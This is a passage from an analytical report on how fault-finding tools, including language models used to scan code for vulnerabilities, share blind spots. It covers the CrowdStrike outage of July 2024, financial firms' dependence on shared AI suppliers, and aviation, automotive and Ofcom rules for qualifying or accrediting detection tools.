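The covariance is positive if the two checkers tend to miss the same faults. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two checkers that tend to miss different faults can do better together than two independent ones.

The first checker in the table is the one from the earlier example, which misses 10% of one half of the faults and 90% of the other half. Every version of the second checker also misses 50% of the faults overall, so they all perform equally well when used alone.

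| Second checker's miss rate on the first half | On the second half | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 41% |
| 30% | 70% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

The bottom row is probably too much to hope for. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to the data from the 27 programs. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. A realistic aim is to move from the first row to the second or third, which is still a considerable gain and requires only choosing a different second tool.

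Under the model, a firm with the budget for five checks and three equally good methods should use the methods two, two and one times, rather than three, one and one. This holds if the firm follows up every fault that *any* check reports. It may not hold if the firm tries to cut false alarms by acting only on faults that most of the checks agree on. Littlewood and colleagues note that, with majority voting among three checks, mixing methods can do worse than using one method for all three.

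### Mistakes that language models share

Companies build language models separately but train them on much the same internet text with similar techniques. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, and 20 models on 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

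In the group of 71, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would have produced 33%. In the group of 349, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one. Sharing an underlying architecture, which the researchers could check only in the larger group, added almost 8. In the smaller group, accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models that both answered a wrongly keyed question correctly would be counted as making the same error. But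 if most of the effect is real, buying the best model from each of two companies provides less variety than it seems to.

Product names also don't reliably show whether two checkers will miss the same faults. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

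These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong. How often all the models are wrong together matters more for fault-finding. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on how strongly each pair's errors correlated predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

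Knowing how often each pair of checkers misses the same faults isn't enough to work out how many faults get past all of them. Suppose there are three checkers and four equally common kinds of fault. In one case, all three checkers miss the first kind, and each checker also misses a different one of the other three kinds. In another case, a different pair of checkers misses each of the first three kinds, and all three checkers find the fourth. In both cases each checker misses 50% of faults and any two checkers both miss 25%, so each pair looks independent. But in the first case a quarter of the faults get past all three checkers, and in the second case none do. A regulator that wants to know how many faults get past all of an industry's tools has to test every tool on the same faults and count the ones that none of the tools finds.

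Other work from 2026 also mostly found that the leading models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between two Google models. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly published weights was only 0.07. However, the leading models were more accurate, so the low correlation might just mean that the open models made more mistakes of their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

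*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some correlation would appear even among forecasters who had nothing in common, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is more informative, but only if they faced similar questions.

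### Overlap between models that search for vulnerabilities

Code is very different from general knowledge questions, but earlier research on vulnerabilities also suggested that models' successes and failures overlap. *QuiLL* (2025) found that GPT-4 and other models of its time largely detected the same known vulnerabilities, and that some were missed by all of them. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested repair instead and found that models tended to succeed on the same relatively easy vulnerabilities.

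The best measurement so far comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026). The researchers ran 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software, twice each, over about 150 files of a real program that passes requests to language models. Nobody had published the program's vulnerabilities, so the models could not have memorised them. The researchers removed duplicates, had a model from another family review each finding, and tried to confirm each one with a working demonstration. This left 265 separate security faults.

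The best combination, built on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 faults (60.4%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the faults (14.3%) were each found by only one model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde reasonably see this as an argument for combining models, since a firm that used only the best one would have missed 105 known faults. But the 38 faults are also evidence that the models share blind spots, because 23 of the 24 models missed each of them twice. An average run found about 26% of the 265 faults. If every run had an independent 26% chance of finding each fault, the chance of 46 runs all missing a particular fault would be less than one in a million. These faults must have been much harder than average for nearly every model, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument.

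The comparison covers only one program, and some of the variety comes from the different supporting software that the companies' models ran in. Some of the 265 may also be risks that the program's maintainers have already accepted or dealt with elsewhere. These limits don't change the main result much. A firm that wants variety presumably doesn't care whether it comes from the model or the supporting software.

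Pairing a language model with a static analyser is the obvious way to apply Littlewood and Miller's advice. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models did well on familiar attacks such as SQL injection and on passwords written into the code. They did worse on missing resource limits, insecure connections and the same flaw repeated in many places. A static analyser checks for these systematically. Snyk sells a static analyser and used that analyser's findings as the correct answers. The test therefore can't show which kind of tool finds more, but it supports the idea that the two miss different faults.

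Even a single model can find different kinds of faults when it is given different information. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a map of which functions call which, the models reported fewer secrets left in log files and more faults that let an attacker redirect the program's requests, even where the total number of findings stayed about the same. A firm that can afford only one model could therefore get some of the benefit of using several by running it a second time with different information.

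### Estimating how many faults remain

The overlap between the faults two tools find can also help a firm estimate how many faults both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one tool finds 40 real faults and another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second tool found half of the first tool's 40. If it finds half of *all* the faults, its 30 must be half the total, so the program has about 60. Together the tools have found 50 different faults, which leaves about 10. In general, if the tools find *a* and *b* faults, with *c* in common,

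estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

The weak point is the assumption that the second tool is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as one it found. Suppose a program has 100 faults of the kind in the earlier example, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each tool finds 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. On average, both tools find 41 of the same faults, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the tools have found 59 different faults, so the firm would conclude that about two remain, when there are 41.

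Both tools miss the faults that are hard to find, so those faults barely affect any of the three numbers in the formula. The search appears more complete when the tools miss more of the same faults.

Real data show the same problem. The two runs of GLM-5.3 found 127 and 115 faults, with 82 in common, so together they found 160. The formula gives a total of about 178, so the firm would expect another 18. The other models found 105 faults that both runs had missed, which raises the total to at least 265. Even 265 is too low. The final list of confirmed findings on this program, which also includes ordinary bugs, had 841 entries, and 65 of them were not found by any of the 48 runs.

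Two runs of one model are about as similar as two checks can be, so this is a hard test of the method. Tools that work differently should give a better estimate. But tools with opposite strengths, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, would have only nine faults in common and give an estimate of 278, which is far too high, though overestimating is safer than underestimating. The estimate also rises when false alarms from one tool go undetected, or when nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same fault.

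When tools work in similar ways, the estimate of remaining faults is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 50 gives the firm good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of two is a much weaker reason to stop. Planting known faults, which a later section covers, avoids part of this problem, but only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

### One excellent tool or several different ones

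Requiring a variety of tools doesn't help if the additional tools are bad. In the October study, the two weakest models found an average of 21 and 11.5 faults per run. Even if they had never found the same fault twice, two runs of each would have found 65, about half of what GLM-5.3 found in a single run. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about programs, since a pair built by two very different methods can be less reliable than a pair built by the better method alone. Sometimes it is better to buy a single program built to a higher standard.

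Variety also has drawbacks besides the price of the tools. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help catch mistakes in the requirements. A security team that has to learn three tools may use all of them badly.

Chen offers some of the strongest evidence for choosing one good model. On a hard set of questions, the best of 15 models answered 85% correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%, so combining them could in principle remove most of the errors. But methods for choosing which model to trust on each question captured almost none of that gain, even on an easier mix of questions, because the questions contained no sign of which model would answer them correctly.

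A firm looking for vulnerabilities doesn't have to choose between its models. It can collect all their findings and, for many kinds of fault, run the program to see which are real. It therefore has a good chance of achieving the gain that Chen's methods couldn't, provided it has enough people to check the findings that can't be confirmed automatically.

A firm that has paid for the best model can usually afford a decent second one as well. Galea Curmi and Wilde recorded a cost of about $105 for a run of GLM-5.3, which found 121 faults on average. A run of GPT-5.6 Luna, from a different company, cost about $12 and found 105.5. Those costs leave out the work of reviewing the findings, which may well cost more than the runs. The firm should probably choose a second model that differs from the first, rather than the one with the next-highest score.

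Suppose the 100 firms in an industry write their own software, and all use the same excellent tool, which misses 10% of the kinds of fault an attacker might exploit. If an attacker tries one kind of fault at random, all 100 firms are exposed 10% of the time and none are exposed otherwise, for an average of 10. Now suppose each firm instead uses one of many weaker tools, each of which misses a random 30% of the kinds of fault. About 30 firms are then exposed every time, three times the average with the shared tool.

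It is worse only if losing all 100 firms at once would do more than ten times as much harm as losing 30. That is unlikely for small online shops but quite possible for banks that settle payments with each other. The next section describes what happened when one shared product failed across many industries in a day.

Attackers also don't choose faults at random. An attacker with access to the shared tool can run it to find a kind of fault it misses, then use that fault to expose all 100 firms every time. Variety is therefore more valuable against attackers than against accidents. But this example assumes that different tools have unrelated blind spots, which isn't true of real tools. Some kinds of fault would get past the tools at far more than 30 of the firms, and a patient attacker would look for those.

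The advantage of using different tools is clearest for shared components such as curl or OpenSSL, where scans with the same model would mostly find the same faults and one firm's discovery can protect everyone. A regulator could let each firm use the strongest tool it can get on its own code, and have the industry pay for a range of tools to check the code that firms share.

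## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack and tries to stop it. A mistake, rather than an attack, caused the crashes. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports that they grounded flights, took television broadcasts off air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers.

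Falcon's sensor runs on each customer's computer, partly inside the kernel, the core of Windows. This lets it load early and catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault in the kernel stops the whole computer. Nolan (2024), in *Consequences of Compliance*, describes machines stuck in a boot loop, crashing each time they restarted.

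### How the faulty file got through

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor and, between releases, sending out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attacks on the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information that a detection pattern could refer to, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

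For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing item. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July (CrowdStrike, 2024), CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. An automated checker called the Content Validator had passed both because it assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 items. When Windows next notified a sensor about a message between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st item from a list of 20 without first checking the list's length. It read memory past the end of the list, and the computer crashed. The C function in the section on static analysis also omits a length check, but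 it writes past the end instead of reading.

CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the company released the patterns because of its tests before the March release, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the success of the earlier releases. None of these could have revealed the fault, because the tests and the earlier releases never used the 21st item, and the validator was built on the assumption that the item existed.

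CrowdStrike hadn't tested the new file by loading it on a few Windows computers, which would almost certainly have crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that the pattern files apparently didn't get the same testing before release as new versions of the sensor. Microsoft's certification programme didn't help either, because it tests each new sensor version with the pattern files that are current at the time and so couldn't cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. A regulator that approves a tool once a year would have the same problem if the vendor updates it every day.

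### Missing the same fault and failing on the same day

Monoculture can cause harm in two ways. A shared tool can miss the same fault at every firm that uses it, as the previous section described, or the tool itself can fail at all of them at once, as Falcon did.

People notice an outage within minutes and start repairing it, but a shared blind spot can last for years. Testing missed the FFmpeg vulnerability for 16 years, for example. The first sign of a shared blind spot may be a successful attack on many firms.

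An outage also does serious harm only if a firm's daily business depends on the tool. Falcon ran in the kernel of computers that people were using. If a language model scanning a copy of a bank's source code on an isolated system stops working for a week, the scan will be late, but the bank will still make payments. The risk of an outage would be much greater if firms let AI act on live systems. SEBI has asked for long-term plans to respond to vulnerabilities autonomously, which suggests that firms may move toward this.

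Using more than one product can reduce both harms, but no single arrangement is best for both. Suppose each of two security products has a 1% chance per year of crashing every computer it runs on and misses 30% of attacks, and that all these failures are independent. A firm could use one product everywhere, install each product on half of its computers, or run both on every computer.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a crash on every computer | Yearly chance of a crash on only half | Chance that an attack tried on every computer gets into at least one |
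|---|---|---|---|
| One product everywhere | 1% | None | 30% |
| Each product on half | Under 0.01%, at the same time | About 2% | 51% |
| Both products everywhere | About 2% | None | 9% |

If the firm splits its computers between the products, it is very unlikely to lose them all at once, but an attacker has to get past only one product. If it runs both on every computer, it stops more attacks, but a fault in either product can take down all the computers. Real products tend to miss the same attacks, so the actual gap would be smaller than the one between 51% and 9%.

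Tools that only examine a copy of the code mostly avoid this dilemma, because a crash interrupts only the scan. A bank can run several different such tools over all its code without making an outage more likely.

### Whether compliance rules spread the software

Nolan's essay connects the outage with compliance, as do some critics of regulation. FEE, an American organisation that promotes free markets, cites Connor Harris of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Harris points out that Executive Order 14028 requires federal agencies to use the kind of software that CrowdStrike sells, and sees similar regulatory issues in many private industries, including banking. If these critics are right, a rule requiring firms to test with AI could also lead a whole industry to depend on one product.

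The executive order requires a tool, though it names a kind of software rather than a supplier. Such rules could also lead firms to install software on computers that hardly need it. A firm might be allowed to leave the software off an airport departures board if it documents the reason and protects the board another way, but it is much simpler to tell an auditor that every computer has it.

However, an order to federal agencies doesn't explain why airlines and television stations bought Falcon. They may have had other rules to follow, but they also had good reason to fear attacks. CrowdStrike entered the market in 2011, ten years before President Biden signed the order.

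A requirement for a kind of software also doesn't explain why firms chose a particular supplier. The Internet Governance Project (2024) describes a global market worth almost $15 billion with many competing firms. Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* puts CrowdStrike's share at 18%. A firm that only wanted to satisfy an auditor could have chosen from many other suppliers.

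The Internet Governance Project links the outage to a different kind of regulation. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to make certain products work with those of its competitors. With that order in mind, Microsoft later gave other security companies an approved way into the Windows kernel. This gave customers more choice, but it also let mistakes by more companies crash Windows. If Microsoft had kept those companies out of the kernel, CrowdStrike's file probably couldn't have done so much damage. But far more firms might then have relied on Microsoft's own security product, which would have been a worse monoculture.

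Compliance rules probably led firms to install this kind of software on more computers, but it isn't clear how many more, and the rules are a poor explanation for CrowdStrike's success in particular. Better evidence would come from comparing how quickly firms adopted the software in industries with such a rule and in similar industries without one.

### How many financial firms share AI suppliers

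There are fewer suppliers of leading AI models than of security software. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report "limited alternatives" for models and computing power. The consortium's members come from public authorities and private firms, and the finding came partly from a survey within their own professional network, so it doesn't measure the whole market.

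The Bank of England and the FCA ran a larger survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded. Outside suppliers provided 39% of their AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered most important, the suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%.

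The three largest providers of cloud services and computing power had 79% of the reported relationships, up from 73% in 2024. That figure doesn't cover AI models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers had 44% of mentions, so the supply of models was much less concentrated than the supply of computing that year. But the 44% may understate firms' dependence on the same models, because products from different vendors can run on one underlying model.

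The regulators warn that different firms answered in different years, which limits comparisons. A few large firms also dominate the results, with ten firms accounting for 43% of all the systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The survey covers every use of AI, so it doesn't show how many banks test their code with the same model.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. CrowdStrike's customers likewise relied on the company's checks, and the company relied on its validator.

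The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) discusses both harms of monoculture. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warns that if many firms use the same model components or data, an unknown error could cause them all to misjudge the same risks. The committee compares this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that shared cyber vulnerabilities in widely used models could increase the impact of a large attack. It also describes how an outage of one or more key models could leave firms unable to make urgent payments, and gives the CrowdStrike outage as an example of such disruption.

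These are scenarios, not measurements, and the committee also says that openly available models could reduce concentration. But the correlated errors in the previous section make the committee's concern about common weaknesses more credible, even for firms that use different suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that advances in AI are deepening the connections between financial firms "through common technologies and providers".

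So far, British regulation deals better with outages than with shared blind spots. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, so financial regulators can oversee the resilience of their services. A cloud company could meet every resilience requirement while an AI model running on its service missed the same vulnerability at every bank that used it.

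Model changes are another concern. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for February (2026) note that firms may have limited control over changes that suppliers make, often at short notice. Suppose a supplier replaces a model with one that finds more faults overall but is worse at finding some kinds, such as missing permission checks. On the same day, every customer's scans would start missing more of those faults. Nothing would crash, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

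### What large suppliers can do better, and what CrowdStrike changed

Large suppliers can afford more testing than small ones, and they can repair a fault for all their customers at once. CrowdStrike wrote its first correction on the day of the outage and added the missing length check on 25 July. By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online, and a corrected version of every affected sensor was scheduled for 9 August. CrowdStrike also checked whether any of its other features had the same mismatch, and hired two outside companies to review its code. A small supplier might have struggled to do this so quickly.

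A computer that crashes whenever it starts can't reliably download a correction, so customers' own staff had to do much of the recovery. CrowdStrike could easily have afforded to try each new file on a few computers first, but it hadn't done so. A small supplier could make the same mistake, but fewer computers would crash.

Security companies have good reason to release updates quickly, since extra testing gives attackers more time to use techniques that the software doesn't yet recognise. Fortune (2024) reports that customers may need patches several times a day, and that organisations often automate them because their staff are overstretched.

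After the outage, CrowdStrike accepted some delay in releasing updates. It said it would test each new set of patterns before release, try values other than wildcards in every position, and send updates to successively larger groups of computers. Between groups, it watches for crashes and withdraws the update if it finds a problem. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed on 19 July, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That would still have caused trouble for their owners, but it probably would not have disrupted airlines worldwide.

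Customers can now also choose when and where to install the pattern files. A hospital could update its office computers first and those in its operating theatres a day later. If every customer waited for others to install the files first, a fault would stay hidden, but CrowdStrike's own staged releases make this less likely.

These changes make outages less likely but don't directly help with shared blind spots, because an update that misses an attack can pass through every stage without crashing anything. For AI tools, a bank would need advance notice of a new model version and time to test it on known faults while the old version keeps running. The consortium's February discussion suggests banks can't yet count on either.

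## Rules that test the tool before relying on it

The financial regulators that encourage AI testing don't explicitly ask firms to find out how many faults an AI tool misses. Civil aviation addressed this problem long before language models existed. An aircraft maker may use almost any software tool, but it needs evidence that the tool is dependable before the tool's output can replace another check.

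### When an aircraft maker has to qualify a tool

DO-178C is the main guidance on software for civil aircraft, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check that software. The European aviation regulator, EASA, recognises both documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and its US counterpart, the FAA, does so in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Neither regulator requires firms to follow them, but a firm that doesn't must show in some other way that its software is safe.

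Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its output to replace or reduce other checks. Under DO-178C, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a firm must qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a check that the standard calls for and nobody verifies its output. For example, a faulty compiler could put errors into an aircraft's software when it translates the code into machine instructions, but firms typically don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program.

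An aircraft maker could run a language model over its code without qualifying it, as long as it kept all its existing checks. To drop a check, it would have to do more than confirm the faults the model reported. The forum says that verifying the output of a fault-finding tool includes confirming the activity the tool replaces. Running the program can confirm that a reported vulnerability is real, but not that the model was right to pass the rest of the code.

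The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could get wrong and how much harm the aircraft's software could do. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where it would have minor effects. The software's level and the standard's three criteria for tools together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies. TQL-1 is the strictest.

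| What the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: fail to detect an error, when the firm also uses its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: fail to detect an error, when the firm relies on it only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

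Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, gives the example of a program that checks whether source code follows the firm's coding rules. The program might miss a violation, but the firm relies on it only for that check, so it falls under criterion 3.

Suppose an analyser looks for calculations whose results are too large for the computer to store. If the firm relies on it only for that check, criterion 3 applies again. If the firm also uses a clean result to skip some of the tests that would have exposed such errors, the same analyser falls under criterion 2. Say the analyser misses 20% of these errors and the tests independently miss 30%. With both checks, 6% of the errors get through. If the firm skips the tests, 20% do.

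Pothon compares dropping tests because of a tool to removing a filter, which is why the tool then needs TQL-4 for the most critical software. TQL-4 requires the firm to have a description of every function in the tool and some of its internal design, and evidence that the tool works as described. A firm that can't get these from the vendor can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it must keep the tests.

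Most tools need only TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1. At TQL-5, the firm writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests it in the environment where its engineers will use it, and considers whether any known problems limit what it can rely on the tool for. It doesn't need records of how the vendor built the tool.

Pothon also describes how a firm can come to rely more on a tool. The firm can start at TQL-5 and keep all its other checks while it records the results. If one of those checks never finds an error, the firm can use that record to help argue for dropping the check. This is a sensible way to introduce a new tool, but a check that finds nothing after the tool has run may be unnecessary, or it may miss the same errors as the tool.

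### What qualification leaves out

A firm can test whether a coding-rule checker reports every missing brace, because everyone agrees on what a missing brace is. A requirement that a tool "finds vulnerabilities" is much harder to define and test. Qualification shows that a tool does what the firm specified, which may be much less than its managers assume.

The aviation rule also applies when a firm *decides* to drop a check. It doesn't cover reviewers who still sign every form but look less carefully because they know a tool has already checked the code. The mammography experiments suggest that this could happen even with a tool that passed all its tests. To detect it, a firm needs to separately measure how well its reviewers perform.

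It is unclear how much tool qualification has contributed to the good safety record of airliners, because aircraft makers also review, test and document their software far more than most firms do. The argument for tool qualification is mostly that it makes sense to require more evidence as a firm gives up more of its other protections.

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, uses similar reasoning but gives more weight to whether anyone would notice the tool's mistake. A carmaker first asks whether a malfunction in the tool could put an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one. If so, it estimates how likely its other measures are to prevent or detect the malfunction. If it has high confidence in those measures, the tool needs no qualification. If its confidence is medium, it needs evidence to qualify the tool, and if its confidence is low,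 it needs more. The evidence required also depends on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be, so a tool for checking brake software needs stronger evidence than one for checking less critical systems.

This handles real workflows well, but the carmaker makes the estimate itself and could easily be too optimistic. It might expect its reviewers to notice most of what a tool misses, even if they struggle with the same hard faults. In the earlier example of two checkers with that problem, the second had an 82% chance of missing a fault that the first had missed. The carmaker could therefore record high confidence and skip qualification because of a second check that hardly helps.

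### Accredited detection tools under the UK Online Safety Act

Aircraft makers choose their own tools and then defend the choice. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 instead lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order an online service to use a particular tool, but only if the tool has passed an accuracy assessment. These tools look for illegal content rather than software faults, but the regulator still has to decide how much evidence it needs before it makes someone rely on a tool.

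Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can issue a technology notice requiring a social media or search service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content shared publicly, or child sexual exploitation and abuse content shared publicly or privately. Ofcom or a body it appoints accredits the technology against minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister.

In December 2024 Ofcom proposed auditing each developer's evidence, possibly followed by independent performance testing. In May 2026 it recommended only the audit. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out the draft standards. Assessors grade the developer's answer to each question, giving 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. They convert the points for each of 16 objectives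 to a score out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for each of the others, and 60 overall.

These scores rate the developer's evidence about a tool, not the tool's accuracy. A tool that scores 80 on performance metrics does not necessarily detect 80% of illegal content. If that objective had five questions, a developer could pass it with four excellent answers and one blank. Developers must report their tool's false alarm rate and show that it can detect illegal content, but Ofcom sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. In principle, a fairly weak tool with thorough documentation could score higher than a strong one with poor records.

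Ofcom had practical reasons for leaving out independent testing. A laboratory would need secure facilities and lawful access to images of child abuse, which very few organisations are allowed to handle. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that the scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up with independent testing, and £233,000 to £1.8 million without it. Ofcom also worried that the extra cost and complexity would put developers off applying.

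But Ofcom's own reasoning also shows why independent tests matter. Some respondents wanted every developer to test its tool on the same data. Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly or had processed the data to make their tools look more accurate. The same doubt applies to the results developers will submit to the audit. The audit does provide the independent evaluation of the evidence that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had asked for. But auditors who see only a developer's results can't tell how the tool performs on fresh data.

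Accreditation makes a tool eligible for a notice, but Ofcom must still decide that requiring it on a particular service is necessary and proportionate. At that stage, it will consider whether to commission an independent test of the tool's compatibility with the service. A test could reveal poor performance before the tool affects millions of people, but Ofcom hasn't promised to commission one every time.

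The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. In May, Ofcom had not yet decided who would accredit tools. PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to design and set up, and each accreditation to take 4 to 9 months. If most of that work began only in September, no tool is likely to be accredited before the middle of 2027.

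### False alarms and private messages

Illegal images make up a tiny share of what people send, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service carries 10 million images a day, of which 100 are illegal. A tool that detects 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000 would find 90 illegal images and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the tool would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent image in 110,000.

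A false alarm here can do far more harm than a mistaken warning about a line of code. The ICO's example is a tool that wrongly links somebody to terrorism or child abuse. Human reviewers could clear most innocent people, but only by looking at their private pictures. Ofcom agrees that false alarms matter and will consider the false alarm rate again before it issues a notice. A published limit on that rate would still give developers and users a clearer idea of what Ofcom will accept.

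Other respondents objected to any scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The social network X argued that a service can't identify specific content in such messages without compromising the encryption. Others warned that attackers might recreate abuse images from the digital fingerprints that some tools use to recognise them. Ofcom replied that it can't judge these risks during accreditation because it doesn't yet know which service will use the tool, and that it must weigh privacy before issuing a notice.

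That division of work is reasonable, but it means accreditation covers only part of what makes a tool safe to require. A tool could detect illegal images very accurately and still weaken the security of everyone who uses the service. CrowdStrike's security software similarly harmed its own customers when it caused the outage.

### Measuring a detection rate with planted faults

For software tools, an independent tester can avoid much of Ofcom's difficulty, because vulnerable code is legal to own and fairly easy to make. The tester puts known faults into a copy of a program, runs the tool, and counts how many it finds. Rahaman and colleagues used this method on card payment scanners, and DARPA used it in its competition. The method gives a regulator a detection rate, which a qualification file or an audit score may not provide.

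A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of faults a tool finds. If a tool finds 20 of 25 planted faults, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. If it finds 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A tool that finds all 30 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1%, a tool has to find every fault in a test of about 300.

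The test also needs correct code that looks suspicious, such as repaired versions of the same faulty code. Otherwise, a tool that flagged every function would get a perfect score.

A larger test won't help if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Suppose a tool finds 80% of planted faults but only 20% of real ones, and a system has a 30% chance of containing a critical fault. After a clean report, a firm that relied on the 80% figure would put that chance at about 8%, when it was still about 26%. The earlier evidence on static analysers was mixed, so a tester can't assume that planted and real faults are equally hard to find, and should test the tool on a sample of each.

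Using real faults from the past avoids this problem, but developers may have published the faults and their repairs. A language model may then have seen them in training, as with the copied examples in older vulnerability collections. Newly invented faults are secret but may be too easy. A good compromise is to test tools on real, recently discovered but undisclosed vulnerabilities, though there may be few of them and the tester has to protect them carefully.

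Planted faults also lose their value if the tool's maker learns what they are. Suppose a test contains 100 faults, a tool finds half of them, and its maker learns what 30 of them are. If the tool missed 15 of those 30, the maker can add a rule for each and raise the score from 50% to 65%, while the tool gets no better at finding other faults. When Ofcom looked at independent testing, it discussed how to reduce a similar risk, that developers had already used the test data. For planted faults, the tester could publish only total scores and replace some of the faults for every test.

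### Applying the approach to language models

The aviation rule suits language models surprisingly well. Under it, a bank could use any model as an extra check but would need evidence that the model works before using it to replace a penetration test or a human review. At TQL-5, the bank wouldn't need to know how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the model, which neither company is likely to reveal in full.

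Variation between runs is harder to deal with. Under DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, firms could qualify only deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. The FAA later interpreted this rule more loosely, accepting varied output if a firm could show that every possible variation was correct. A model that finds a vulnerability in one run and misses it in the next run on the same code would fail even the looser test.

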